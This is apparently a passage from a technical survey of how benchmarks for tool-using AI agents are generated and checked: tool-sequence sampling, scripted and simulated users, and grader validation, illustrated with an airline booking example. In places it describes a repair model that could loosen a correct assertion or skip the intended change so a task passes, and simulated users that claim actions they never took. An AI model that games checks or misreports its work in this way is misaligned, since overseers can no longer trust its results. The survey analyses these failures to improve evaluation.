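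Training begins with the sequences of the existing tasks. In each of the 3,000 attempts, the sampler draws a length of up to 15 calls and fills it in tool by tool. Gemini-3-Flash then uses the policy and tool descriptions to judge whether a realistic customer request could lead to that sequence. For example, it accepts looking up a reservation and then cancelling it, but rejects cancelling without a lookup. If it accepts the sequence, every run of three tools adds one to the table C⁺. If it rejects the sequence, it also lists the positions at fault, and only the runs that end there add to C⁻. This avoids penalizing a sound opening for a later mistake. Repeated sequences change neither table.

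### One sampling step

Suppose the sampler is building a sequence for Dana's airline, which has three tools, and has already chosen `get_booking` and `search_flights`. With invented counts for what has followed that pair so far, the choice of the next tool looks like this:

| Next tool | C⁺ | C⁻ | S⁺ | S⁻ | S⁺/S⁻ | P at T = 3 | P at T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_booking` | 1 | 1 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 1.00 | 1.9% | 11.6% |
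| `search_flights` | 4 | 7 | 0.441 | 0.763 | 0.58 | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| `change_booking` | 4 | 1 | 0.441 | 0.118 | 3.73 | 97.7% | 83.3% |

For `change_booking`, S⁺ is (4 + 0.1) / (9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.441. A sampler that used only the plausible sequences would rate `change_booking` and a second `search_flights` as equally likely. `change_booking` has the higher ratio because it has appeared in only one implausible sequence, while a second `search_flights` has appeared in seven. `get_booking` also has a higher ratio than `search_flights`, although it has followed this pair in just one plausible sequence.

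If the sampler now picks `change_booking` and the model accepts the finished sequence, that tool's C⁺ rises from 4 to 5 and its ratio rises from 3.73 to 4.19.

### What the plausibility figures measure

Keren and colleagues removed parts of the sampler to see what each contributed in the airline domain. When the sampler drew tools uniformly at random, the plausibility check accepted 6.7% of the sequences. It accepted 16.7% when the sampler used counts from the existing tasks but no training, and 86.7% with the full model. Learning from implausible sequences as well as plausible ones added 10 percentage points after 400 attempts and 20 after 800. The three acceptance rates match 2, 5 and 26 acceptances out of 30, so the samples may have been small, but noise is unlikely to explain the gap between 16.7% and 86.7%.

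Keren and colleagues call these validity rates, but they measure how often a model judges a sequence plausible, and the sampler was trained on judgements of the same kind. Some of the improvement may come from the sampler learning which sequences that model tends to accept. The model also sees only tool names and judges only whether some set of records could make the sequence work, so it would accept `get_booking`, `search_flights`, `change_booking` whether or not flight B had a free seat. Whether an accepted sequence becomes a valid task depends on the request, arguments and records that a model writes afterwards.

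### Choosing sequences and writing tasks around them

After training, the sampler produces a pool of 2,000 different sequences, from which TASTE selects as many as the original benchmark has tasks: 50 for the airline and 114 each for retail and telecom. To avoid near-duplicates, it measures how far apart two sequences are by a weighted edit distance, the lowest total cost of turning one into the other:

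- 0.33 to replace a tool with another of the same type (read or write) whose name starts with the same word;
- 0.66 to replace it with any other tool of the same type;
- 1 to replace it with a tool of the other type, or to insert or delete a call.

Replacing `search_flights` with `get_booking` carries a penalty of 0.66, and replacing it with `change_booking` carries a penalty of 1. Matching on the first word is crude because it treats `get_user_details` and `get_reservation_details` as closely related, although one concerns a customer and the other a booking.

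A clustering algorithm, K-medoids, divides the pool into the required number of groups and takes from each the sequence with the smallest total distance to the others in its group. This favours typical sequences, so an unusual but realistic order of calls is unlikely to be selected. The model that judged plausibility then checks each chosen sequence again. If it rejects one, the next closest member of the group replaces it. If it rejects every sequence in a group, the sampler draws a new pool to find a replacement.

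Two model calls turn a sequence of tools into a task. The first writes a scenario in which the customer gives the agent a reason to make each tool call, in order, and it fills in the arguments. The second writes the database records that the tool calls need. For the three-tool sequence above, the first model call might invent Dana, her booking and her wish for a cheaper flight, and the second might write the table of flights with free seats on B. Code, a policy review by a model and a trial solver then test the draft, which goes back for repair if it fails. After repeated failures, TASTE switches to another sequence from the same group. Sampling and selection cost about $10 per domain. The work on each task costs about $2.50, including a later step that makes the task harder.

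The generator has to give the customer a reason for whatever calls the sampler chose, and the reasons are sometimes contrived. In one retail draft, a customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time because she "accidentally closed the previous one". The drafts are also step-by-step scripts, in which the customer in effect tells the agent what to do next. TASTE removes much of this when it rewrites the tasks to make them harder. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) also start from tool sequences in *MCP-Persona*, a benchmark for agents that use personal applications such as Slack and Instagram, but they had people check each of the 173 tasks against its sequence and add missing context.

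*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) objects more broadly that pipelines starting from successful tool sequences produce too few cases in which a rule blocks the request and the agent has to refuse or find another way. Its own pipeline, which makes training data, starts from the policy. One model turns the rules into database constraints, a second creates records close to the limits of those rules, and a third tries actions until it finds a path to a goal. This yields more conflicts between requests and rules, but the constraints would weaken some benchmark tasks. If the database blocked moving Dana to the basic-fare flight, the agent would learn of its mistake from an error message, and the task would no longer test whether it had read the policy. TASTE can also produce refusals, since its plausibility check accepts sequences that end in lookups before the agent refuses, but its sampling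 formula does not favour such sequences.

### Gains in coverage

Keren and colleagues compared the corrected τ²-bench tasks with the same number of TASTE tasks. In the table, the n-grams are runs of two to six tools. The last row gives the number of distinct runs divided by the total number of runs, averaged over the five lengths. The telecom sequences contain only calls that change something.

| Reference solutions, original → TASTE | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
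|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of calls | 2.84 → 11.36 | 4.82 → 10.66 | 4.53 → 6.50 |
| Different sequences | 30 → 50 | 75 → 114 | 94 → 114 |
| Mean weighted edit distance between tasks | 3.76 → 8.42 | 4.89 → 7.07 | 4.32 → 5.50 |
| Share of unique n-grams | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.39 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.71 |

The largest gains, 124% in edit distance and 111% in unique n-grams, are both in the airline domain, where the sequences also became four times as long. Longer sequences can differ in more places, which inflates the edit distance. The edit distance divided by the average number of calls fell from 1.32 to 0.74. The n-gram gain is harder to explain by length, because longer sequences usually repeat themselves more. But random sequences would also score well on unique n-grams, so the gain is only useful if the sequences are plausible.

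Varied reference solutions might not lead to varied work, because agents don't have to repeat the reference solution's lookups. Keren and colleagues therefore also examined the shortest successful run for each task, or the reference solution if no agent had succeeded. Agents still used the tools in more varied combinations, as the share of unique n-grams in these sequences rose from 0.43 to 0.80 for the airline, from 0.33 to 0.66 for retail and from 0.55 to 0.77 for telecom.

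In a further comparison, Keren and colleagues asked a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, to write 100 airline sequences directly, and drew 100 of the same lengths from the trained sampler. The sampler produced 68 different sequences and the model produced 56. The share of unique n-grams was 0.84 for the sampler and 0.49 for the model. Their edit distances were close, at 3.51 and 3.34 respectively, and the model spread its calls slightly more evenly over the tools. Neither set went through the plausibility check, so the sampler's advantage in variety might shrink once implausible sequences were removed.

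## How a task becomes a user dialogue

A task intent describes what Dana wants, but the agent under test learns this only from her messages. A pipeline can write all her messages in advance, so that every agent receives the same script, or it can give her intent to a user simulator, which composes each reply during the conversation.

Before release, a verifier can read a scripted dialogue from beginning to end. If a simulator plays the user live, the verifier can check only the simulator's instructions and perhaps some trial runs. Agents are scored on later conversations, and the simulator can make a new mistake in any of them.

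The user also has to behave differently in the two formats. A scripted Dana has to mention her booking number before the agent needs it, because she can't answer a question, while a simulated Dana should normally wait until the agent asks. So only the simulated version can test whether the agent asks for the information it lacks.

### Cutting the reference solution into messages

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, describe RUT-Bench, a set of 1,638 scripted tasks that test how agents cope with difficult users. A model first writes each task and annotates it with:

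- a reference trace, which is a reference solution with as few tool calls as possible;
- the state change, meaning the records that those calls create, delete or update;
- assertions about the final state;
- ordering rules, such as checking that a room is free before booking it.

A program runs the trace to confirm these annotations. The pipeline then cuts the trace into segments of consecutive calls, one for each user message, with every call in exactly one segment. A model writes each message, which must give the agent a reason to make the corresponding segment's calls without naming the tools. Scripts have one to three messages, with an average of 1.69.

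Dana's task has the same three-call trace as before. The assertions require R52 to be on flight B, and the ordering rules put the two lookups before the change. With T = 2, the first segment could contain the lookups and the second could contain the change. Dana's opening message then gives her booking number and asks whether there is a cheaper flight to Chicago on 12 May, at any time of day. In her next message, she asks the agent to make the change.

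A verifier model reads the finished dialogue alongside the task, the trace and a list of which calls belong to which message. It makes three checks:

- INTENT: the messages match the task, follow a logical order without repeating each other, and together cover everything the task requires;
- INFER: the agent can work out every goal and every tool parameter from the current message or the earlier conversation;
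- LEAK: the messages contain no tool names, internal identifiers or database terms, apart from any that the original request already states.

Dana's two messages pass if the verifier counts tool results as part of the conversation, because the agent can learn about flight B only from its search. If her opening message left out "R52", the dialogue would fail INFER. If her next message only thanked the agent, the dialogue would fail INTENT, because nobody would have asked for the change. A message that mentioned `change_booking` would fail LEAK. But LEAK checks only for internal identifiers, so it would not catch Dana giving away the answer by asking for the 13:00 flight at $160.

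The verifier returns a pass, a warning or a fail. For a warning or a fail, it also identifies the faulty message and suggests a fix. The pipeline regenerates any dialogue that violates a check.

### Six kinds of difficult user

RUT-Bench then rewrites each ideal dialogue in six ways, one for each kind of difficult behaviour. To see how common these behaviours are, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. It found difficult behaviour in 22.6% of them, most often a request that lacked necessary details.

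The rewriting model may change only the user's wording, not the number or order of the messages, the trace or the target state. A task enters the benchmark only if the ideal dialogue and all six rewrites pass, so each of the 234 tasks has seven versions. The table shows how each rewrite would change Dana's opening message and gives the average success rate of the five proprietary models that Yang and colleagues tested.

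| Behaviour | Dana's opening message | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | "I'm on booking R52 to Chicago on 12 May. Is there a cheaper flight that day? Any time is fine." | 42.9% |
| Goal switching | She makes the same request, but interrupts it to ask about flights to Denver in June. | 39.3% |
| Impatience and hostility | "R52, Chicago, 12 May, any time. Find me something cheaper, and don't waste my morning again." | 38.1% |
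| Information overload | She makes the same request in the middle of a long story about her luggage and her sister's new house. | 35.9% |
| Contradictory constraints | She wants a cheaper flight on 12 May but insists on leaving at 08:00. | 33.7% |
| Fabricated parameters | She asks the agent to use a "Saver Swap" option, which the airline doesn't have. | 31.8% |
| Underspecification | "Can you find me something cheaper?" | 23.5% |

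Using the same target state for all seven versions makes them comparable, but it can make the grader wrong. In the contradictory version, no flight satisfies Dana, because the only 08:00 departure is the one she already has. A sensible agent would ask which condition matters more, but her script contains no answer, and the grader still requires flight B. The vague request has a similar problem when the script never supplies the missing details. Yang and colleagues attribute the large drop on vague requests to agents failing to infer details from context, but some of it may come from agents asking reasonable questions that the script doesn't answer. The results for rude or distracted users are easier to interpret, because their messages still contain everything the agent needs.

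### Checking the plan before writing the dialogue

Writing and checking a script takes a lot of work, so some pipelines check the plan for faults first. Two examples come from benchmarks that test models as judges of conversations. These benchmarks involve no tool use, but building them also requires turning a specification into a faithful dialogue.

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can tell when an assistant has misused what it knows about a user. In one scenario, a user looking for a college course insists on studying online, then says her working hours have changed and a hybrid course is fine. When she later asks for recommendations, one candidate answer takes the change into account, and the other still filters for online courses.

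Before any dialogue is written, the specification sets the facts about the user, which of those facts should affect the answer, the correct recommendation and the single error in the bad answer. A verifier then checks the specification against 11 rules. For example, the bad answer must contain only one kind of error and otherwise be as good as the correct one. If a specification fails, a model revises it once, and the pipeline discards it if it fails again. Another model call expands each accepted specification into a conversation of about 27 turns, without changing the facts or the intended decision.

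The pipeline allows more attempts at the two candidate answers. A validator checks that the error is visible, that it is the intended one and that the answers are otherwise comparable. If an answer fails, the validator returns targeted feedback, with up to three attempts allowed. In total, 403 of 456 specifications made it through the pipeline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the planning, writing and checking.

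Human annotators then examined 100 scenarios. In 12 of them, the bad answer had passed the validator but did not contain the error the specification called for. Annotators who had not seen the specifications also read the dialogues and decided how much each fact about the user should affect the answer. The decisions they agreed on matched the specification for 86.3% of the facts. Some mismatches may be differences of opinion, but checking a specification does not guarantee that readers will understand the dialogue as intended.

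*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates pairs of conversations about the same document, one of which has a single flaw in a single turn, such as an assistant contradicting itself. A judge has to identify the worse conversation, the faulty turn and the type of flaw. If a pair fails any check, the pipeline skips it instead of repairing it. This is reasonable when the pipeline samples documents, flaws and user types at random, because it can start more pairs.

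The check on the plans removed only 6 of 1,200 candidates. After a model wrote the conversations, a check against the plan removed 163 more, and a check of every factual claim against the document removed another 210, leaving 821. Almost all the detected faults therefore appeared only when a model turned a sound plan into text.

RankJudge gives its verifier the intended labels, which specify the worse conversation and the flaw's location and type. Like giving a verifier the reference solution, this makes checking easier, but the verifier could accept a flaw that a reader without the labels would miss or classify differently. Tang and colleagues audited 120 pairs that had passed and found 17 (about 14%) ambiguous or mislabelled. The rate in PersEvalBench's audit was similar, at 12%, but the two audits counted different faults, so comparing them can't show whether PersEvalBench's repairs helped.

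### Keeping the conversations that succeed

The second stage of APIGen-MT uses a live user simulator to turn approved blueprints into training conversations. The simulator receives the user's instruction and a persona, but nothing about the tools or the database. It gradually reveals its request to a GPT-4o agent, which makes the tool calls. A program then checks the final state and the agent's answers against the blueprint. The pipeline tries each task up to three times and keeps every distinct conversation that passes both checks. Prabhakar and colleagues report a 67% success rate for this stage.

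The simulated user can behave badly even in a conversation that reaches the right outcome. If the simulated Dana asked for flight B by name, the agent would probably succeed, and the conversation would enter the training set. A failed conversation is equally hard to interpret, because either the agent or the simulator could have caused the failure.

Prabhakar and colleagues found that simulators can drift from their instructions over several turns, or be misled by the agent. So they had the simulator write four candidate replies each time, critique them, and choose one. In five trials on τ-bench's shop tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average success rate from 62.8% to 67.0% and reduced the variance between trials from 11.1 to 2.6. Since the agent was the same, the simpler simulator's mistakes had probably made it fail some tasks.

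Another approach is to check the conversation as well as the outcome. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training Verifier to Assessing Complex Real-World Tool-Use Trajectories*, had a committee of models judge in each round whether the user stayed coherent, the agent behaved sensibly and each tool call made sense. They used these judgments to train a small verifier, which kept 71% of a set of synthetic shop conversations. A model trained on the conversations it kept scored 34.2 on τ-bench's shop tasks, compared with 16.6 for the same model trained on the whole set.

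Even so, models often miss faults in a conversation. Sun and colleagues tested verifiers on 165 conversations that people had labelled as good or bad. GPT-4o passed more than a third of the 105 bad ones. The trained verifier passed 20 of them, but it also rejected 17 of the 60 good ones.

### How simulated users go wrong

Even with a correct blueprint, the simulated user may reveal too much, contradict its brief or end the conversation early. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured such errors on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with GPT-5.5 as the agent in every run and seven different models playing the user. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria based on the user's brief, another model checked the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations. The simulated user had broken its brief in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

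The simulator's most common error was giving out information too early, which it did 480 times. One simulated phone customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002," although its brief had told it to wait for the agent to ask. Such errors lowered the agent's success rate by only about four percentage points on average, and in many settings the rate went up. In successful conversations, they also saved the agent about one tool call. The agent thus gets full credit for a task that has lost one of its steps.

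The simulated user strayed from its goal less often, in 134 cases, but this was far more damaging, lowering the agent's success rate by 52 percentage points. These cases include stopping too soon and accepting an outcome that the brief rules out. If the simulated Dana said goodbye before the agent had called `change_booking`, or decided to keep her morning flight after all, the agent would fail even if it had made no mistake.

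Simulators also report things that never happened. In one conversation, the simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool for doing so, and the phone stayed in airplane mode.

Two studies cover the same three environments, so their results can be compared. Barres and colleagues at Sierra had people annotate conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. They counted an error as critical if it made the task impossible to complete. The last column gives Jain and Sandhu's results, averaged over their seven simulators.

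| Environment | Conversations with any error (people, 2025) | With a critical error (people, 2025) | With a broken criterion (model judge, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% | 22% |
| Shop | 40% | 12% | 18% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% | 45% |

Telecom has the fewest errors in the 2025 study and the most in the 2026 one. Barres and colleagues attribute the low rate to the simulated phone, because the simulated customer can act only through its tools and sees the phone's real state. But tools restrict a simulator's actions more than what it discloses, and disclosing information too early was the most common fault in Jain and Sandhu's study. The two studies also used different simulators and judges, so their figures don't show a trend.

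The model judge also missed some errors. A program compared the customer's tool calls with the required ones in 658 telecom conversations and found 54 in which the customer had skipped a required action. The judge had marked every criterion as passed in 23 of those 54.

Other benchmarks report much lower error rates. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), where agents must search a collection of documents, annotators found critical user errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents that consult a user while working with tools, reports that 4 of 312 simulated replies (1.3%) were wrong. If each conversation had six replies and the errors were independent, about 7% of conversations would contain a wrong reply.

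The choice of simulator can also change an agent's score. In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, GPT-5.5 scored between 64% and 92% on the airline tasks, depending on which model played the customer. AppWorld-UL found much less variation; on one of its measures, the standard deviation across simulators was 2.2 points. At least for tasks like those in τ-bench, two agents' scores are comparable only if the same model played the user for both.

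### Catching the errors during a run

Nobody can check a live conversation before a benchmark is released, so some benchmarks check the user simulator during the conversation. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), where a simulated user discusses a programming task with the agent, the simulator has a step for revising its replies. Human annotators found no fault with the simulator in 97.5% of dialogues, compared with 82.5% without this step.

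*From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which agents talk with a simulated user to answer questions about hospital records. One model checks each of the simulated user's replies before it reaches the agent. After the conversation, another model reads the whole transcript, and if the simulated user broke its instructions, the benchmark discards the conversation and runs it again with an explanation of the mistake. The simulated user has no access to the database or the correct answer, so it can't reveal them.

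They rerun such conversations whether or not the agent succeeded. Checking only failed conversations would remove the errors that hurt agents but keep the ones that helped them, which would inflate the scores. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, concentrates on errors that can corrupt the result. It checks whether users withhold necessary information, repeat requests that the agent has already fulfilled, or hang up in the same turn they give an essential detail.

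All these checks compare the simulator with its brief, but a simulated user who follows the brief perfectly can still behave unlike a real customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared agents' conversations with simulated users and with people. Agents omitted information or got it wrong at a rate of 31.4% with simulated users and 12.2% to 23.6% with people, depending on the group. The people made more mistakes than the simulated users did, by being ambiguous, misunderstanding, or following only part of what the agent told them. A simulator that keeps strictly to its brief will rarely expose an agent to such mistakes.

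## Finding tasks that cannot be solved

An agent will fail a task that has no solution, even if the simulated user makes no mistakes. A pipeline can rule out many such tasks by running the reference solution and checking that the grader passes the result. *FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in a four-part test of the command-line tasks it generates to train agents.

### Four conditions for accepting a task

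Let E be the specification of the environment, s₀ the initial state and s\* the state after the reference solution has run. G(s) is true if the grader passes state s. Shi and colleagues keep a task only if this formula is true:

```
B(E) ∧ ¬G(s₀) ∧ (s* ≠ ⊥) ∧ G(s*)
```

B(E) means that the environment builds and starts, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⊥ stands for a failed run of the reference solution. Each condition catches a different kind of fault:

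| Condition | Faults it catches | Example in Dana's task |
|---|---|---|
| B(E) | Missing packages, damaged files, services that don't start | The flight database doesn't load. |
| ¬G(s₀) | A goal that already holds, or a grader that passes anything | R52 is on flight B from the start. |
| s\* ≠ ⊥ | A reference solution that doesn't run | Flight B is full, so `change_booking` fails. |
| G(s\*) | A solution and a grader that disagree about the outcome | The solution moves R52 to B, but the grader expects D. |

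Each of the two grader runs starts in its own clean container, an isolated copy of the environment, so files left over from one run can't affect the other.

The second condition, the do-nothing test, is that an agent that takes no action must not pass. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) cites a finding that do-nothing agents passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In some tasks, though, leaving the records alone is correct. If Dana insists on flight C, which has the wrong fare type, the agent should refuse, so the correct final state is the same as the initial one. A strict do-nothing test would remove all such tasks.

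*NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on digital collectibles recorded on a blockchain, labels each task as feasible, infeasible or in need of clarification. An agent that does nothing may pass a feasible task only if the goal already holds at the start. An agent that always stops must pass exactly the infeasible tasks, and one that always asks a question must pass exactly those that need clarification. Each infeasible label also needs supporting evidence from the local blockchain, which guards against calling a task impossible merely because nobody wrote a working solution.

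A grader can meet both of FACET's conditions and still ignore most of what it should check. If Dana's grader tested only whether R52 had left flight A, it would fail the initial state and pass the reference solution, but it would also pass an agent that moved her to flight C. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) call these two conditions "necessary but weak" and add a third in *APIFlow-Bench*, a benchmark of long sequences of requests to web services. They corrupt the evidence behind each of the grader's checks, and the grader must then reject the result. In Dana's case, a program could take the correct final database, put R52 on flight C, and confirm that the grader rejects it.

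### What a working reference solution leaves open

The acceptance formula tests only whether the environment, the solution and the grader fit together. It doesn't include the instruction, so the task would still meet all four conditions if someone replaced Dana's request with unrelated text. FACET does have a model compare outlines of the instruction and the solution at an earlier stage.

The formula therefore can't detect when a solution relies on unstated facts, which *Good Benchmarks* warns about. For example, the solution to an encryption task might use a key that the agent isn't given. The problem is common in synthetic tasks, where the author scrambles some information and the agent has to recover it. Because the author knows the original, they may not notice that the scrambled version no longer contains enough information to reconstruct it.

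A successful replay of a task's reference solution proves that some sequence of calls earns a pass, but not that an agent could find that sequence from the instruction and the results of its own calls. Benchmark papers sometimes claim more than this. *ContractBench* (2026), which has 33 tasks involving conditions such as expiring tokens and rate limits, concludes that every task is "provably solvable" because the reference solutions passed the grader in all 330 runs, with ten random seeds per task.

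A replay also tests only one route through the environment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes checks on purchased and generated command-line tasks, warns that reference scripts may not use the paths that agents find and can hide basic faults in the environment. Its team also had a model read agents' successful runs to find problems, such as missing tools, that had interfered with the intended solution. An agent that works around a missing tool still passes, so the score alone wouldn't reveal the fault.

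### Writing the solution before the grader

FACET builds and repairs the environment before it writes the rest of the task. A model then inspects the resulting files and services and writes the instruction, followed by the reference solution. After the pipeline runs the solution, a model writes the grader with access to the initial and final states. If a file's name differs from the one in the plan, the later parts can use the real name.

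Shi and colleagues compared this order with two others on the same 100 scenarios. In one, the model wrote the grader before the solution. In the other, it wrote the instruction, solution and grader in a single call.

| | Solution before grader | Grader first | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached validation | 99 | 91 | 96 |
| Valid before repair | 46 (46.5%) | 22 (24.2%) | 36 (37.5%) |
| Repair rounds allowed | 5 | 3 | 3 |
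| Failures repaired | 37 of 53 | 41 of 69 | 29 of 60 |
| Final yield from 100 scenarios | 83 | 63 | 65 |

The pipeline that wrote the solution before the grader had two more rounds of repair, so comparing the final yields isn't fair. Paired tests avoid this problem by using the results before repair for the 88 scenarios that reached validation under all three orders. Writing the solution before the grader succeeded on 29 scenarios where writing the grader first failed, and the reverse happened on 9 (p = 0.0017). When compared with writing everything at once, the counts were 27 and 18 (p = 0.233), a difference that could easily be chance.

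When the grader was written first, 56.5% of the failures were inconsistencies between parts of the task over what it required. The share was 37.7% when the solution was written first. Writing everything at once reduced it to 13.3%, but more of those drafts referred to files, formats or paths that didn't match the environment, or had problems with software dependencies.

However, the comparison measures agreement between the solution and the grader, and a grader written from the solution's results is likely to agree with them even when they are wrong. Suppose Dana's reference solution moved her to flight D, on the wrong day. A grader based on it would require flight D, and the draft would meet all four conditions. A grader written independently would probably expect flight B, and the mismatch would expose the mistake. Some of the extra failures in the grader-first arm may therefore have exposed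 real mistakes in the solutions.

The 46-to-36 lead over writing everything at once is also less clear than it looks. Before repair, reference solutions ran successfully in 45 of the 96 all-at-once drafts, almost the same rate as the other arm's 46 of 99. That count fell to 36 because nine of the all-at-once graders passed a deliberately incomplete solution. But Shi and colleagues had such solutions for 95 of the 96 all-at-once drafts and only 7 of the 99 in the other arm, so equal testing might have found weak graders there too.

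### Repairing only the faulty part

When a FACET task fails validation, a model reads the record of the run, decides which part is at fault and sends only that part for repair. This is usually the environment after a build error, the reference solution after a crash in that solution, and the grader after a faulty assertion. If the instruction mentions something that doesn't exist, the model decides whether to change the instruction or the environment. Leaving the working parts unchanged avoids some of the accidental damage that a complete rewrite can cause.

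An error in one part of a task can make another part fail. In the third round of Dana's task, the reference solution crashes because the flight is full, but the flight records are what need repair. A model that edited the solution instead might take the shortcut of leaving Dana on her old flight. Editing the grader carries a similar risk, because a model can satisfy the formula by loosening an assertion until the reference solution passes, even if the assertion was correct.

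FACET allows up to three repairs of the environment and up to five of the finished task. During environment repairs, the pipeline also gives the model the original specification, so that it doesn't remove a requirement just to make the build succeed. After every repair, the pipeline rebuilds the environment and repeats all the checks from a clean start. It never accepts a task from a container that a model has changed, because that container may hold a file or package that the task's own setup doesn't provide.

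Repair was much more productive in FACET than in AssetForge, perhaps because AssetForge's generator had already fixed the easy errors before submitting its drafts. Of the 7,446 FACET tasks that entered validation, 2,856 passed on the first attempt. Repair fixed 3,222 of the 4,590 failures, or 70%, so more than half of the final 6,078 tasks had needed repair.

### Anchor: generating the parts from one specification

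In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues gave three pipelines the same 500 inputs. The simplest, which wrote every part from a fixed text plan, produced a complete set of files for 437 inputs, but only 78 of the resulting tasks passed validation. FACET produced 395 complete sets, and 350 passed, including 168 after repair. The pipelines differed in too many ways to identify the cause of this gap, but the simplest pipeline's results show how often a task can have all its parts and still fail validation.

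Rana and Ivanov call the underlying problem "artifact drift", where the instruction, environment, reference solution and grader describe slightly different versions of the same task. Their method, Anchor, is meant to prevent this by generating all four from a single specification. They used it to make ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used business management program.

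A specialist first describes a type of work, including its decisions, rules and objective, such as spending as little as possible. An engineer turns the description into a constraint program, which is a set of variables, conditions on them and a quantity to minimize or maximize. The pipeline then draws specific prices, quantities and deadlines at random. A solver either finds a provably best solution or rejects the draw. For each accepted draw, separate pieces of code write the instruction, the initial records, the reference solution and the grader from the same solved program. The grader accepts any final state that obeys the rules and does as well as the solver, so the agent can choose a different supplier from the one in the reference solution if it costs the same.

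For Dana's task, the program would contain the flight table, the fare rule, her travel date and the goal of paying less than she does now. The solver would choose flight B. If B were full, no flight would meet the conditions, and the solver would reject the draw before it became a task. Changing B's price would update the records, the solution and the grader together, so it couldn't cause the mismatch that changing the price alone would. To get its 300 tasks, Anchor rejected 732 draws, 275 of them in a quick check before solving and 457 during solving.

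Because the code that writes the parts can contain errors, Rana and Ivanov also check the results in four ways:

- An agent that does nothing must score zero, which it did on all 300 tasks.
- The reference solution must earn full marks, which it also did on all 300.
- A model reads the instruction, initial records, solution, grader and constraint program together and reports contradictions.
- An alarm goes off if an agent obeys every rule and still beats the solver's best result, since either the program or the grader must then be wrong. This didn't happen in 16,159 runs.

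When a check finds a fault, the team corrects the specification or the code that translates it, then regenerates every affected task.

None of this helps if the shared specification is wrong. If the specialist left out the fare rule, the solver would pick flight C at $120, and the instruction, records, solution and grader would all be consistent with a change that the airline forbids. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge this limit. Ten experienced practitioners spent about 40 hours in total on interviews and task review. The method also suits only tasks whose rules and results a program can express. It would be hard to write a constraint program for negotiating with a supplier, for example.

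### VeriGen: graders that run can still be wrong

Many desktop tasks have no such mathematical model, so a pipeline has to test each grader in the actual software. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with VeriGen, a pipeline that writes training tasks for agents that use a mouse and keyboard. One model proposes a task and its grader. A second reads them for ambiguity and faulty logic. A third carries out actions in a live copy of the desktop to check whether the goal is reachable and whether the grader scores the result correctly. The next version incorporates the second and third models' findings.

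Lv and colleagues removed parts of the pipeline to see how much each contributed:

| Pipeline | Graders that execute |
|---|---|
| Complete | 94.5% |
| Without the rule validator | 86.2% |
| Without the model that makes fixes | 78.1% |
| Without the model that judges drafts | 62.3% |

Each component helps, but the percentages measure only whether the grader's code runs. A grader could run without errors and still pass every attempt or look for Dana's booking on the wrong flight.

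In a human audit from the same study, experts examined 160 recorded runs, ten for each application, and agreed with the grader on 82.5% of them. The grader had passed 11 of the 43 runs that the experts considered failures, and failed 17 of the 117 that they considered successes. Wrongly failing a run can make a solvable task look impossible, so these errors also affect any test that relies on an agent's success.

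### Trial solvers

Wan and colleagues test their instructions much as HERA does, with a solver that hasn't seen the reference solution. The solver attempts each short task ten times, using the same software that later scores the agents under test, and the task enters APIFlow-Bench only if at least three attempts succeed. They chose a weaker model as the solver than the one that wrote the tasks, because the stronger model passed so often that the tasks left little room to measure improvement.

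If the solver falls short, a model revises the task using the records of the failed attempts. The default settings allow three revisions and one new proposal. APIFlow-Bench also joins short tasks into chains of up to 20, with each task continuing from the state left by the previous one. When the pipeline couldn't produce an acceptable next task, it ended the chain instead of making the task easier. Two of the 13 chains stopped early, one after 5 tasks and the other after 14.

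The solver was good at exposing missing information. Wan and colleagues added obstacles to make tasks harder, such as extra requirements on a request. Obstacles that the solver could discover from documentation or a truthful error message didn't make the tasks much harder, but its success rate fell to zero when it had no way to discover a requirement. They ban such requirements, partly because an agent that guesses may pass by luck while one that correctly reports that it can't continue fails.

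A success rate of zero doesn't prove that a task is broken. *SearchArt* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates training questions for search agents. If at least one of several attempts reaches the reference answer, the pipeline treats this as evidence that a valid path exists. If none does, the question may be too hard or ambiguous, or its reference answer may be wrong, so the pipeline runs stronger checks. Requiring three successes in ten attempts is stricter. A sound task that the solver completes 20% of the time would have only about a one-in-three chance of passing, so this filter can remove valid tasks because they are hard.

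The finished benchmarks contain the same uncertainty. In APIFlow-Bench, 18 of the 226 chained tasks remained unsolved after all 19 models had made five attempts each, even though the reference solutions pass. The trial solver had attempted the short tasks separately but never the whole chains. These 18 may be very hard, or their instructions may omit something that the grader requires. Wan and colleagues do not determine which. Keren and colleagues read by hand the 15 tasks in their TASTE benchmark that no agent had solved. They judged all 15 valid and attributed the failures to the agents.

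FACET accepts tasks without first having an agent try to solve them. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro later completed 20.9% of the tasks in one attempt each. More than half of its failed runs missed only one or two checks, and Shi and colleagues found that agents often did the main work but overlooked a small requirement. Agents would also miss only one or two checks if those checks tested a requirement that the instruction never stated, so low success rates alone can't show that these tasks are difficult for a good reason.

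### Shuffled calls and missing arguments

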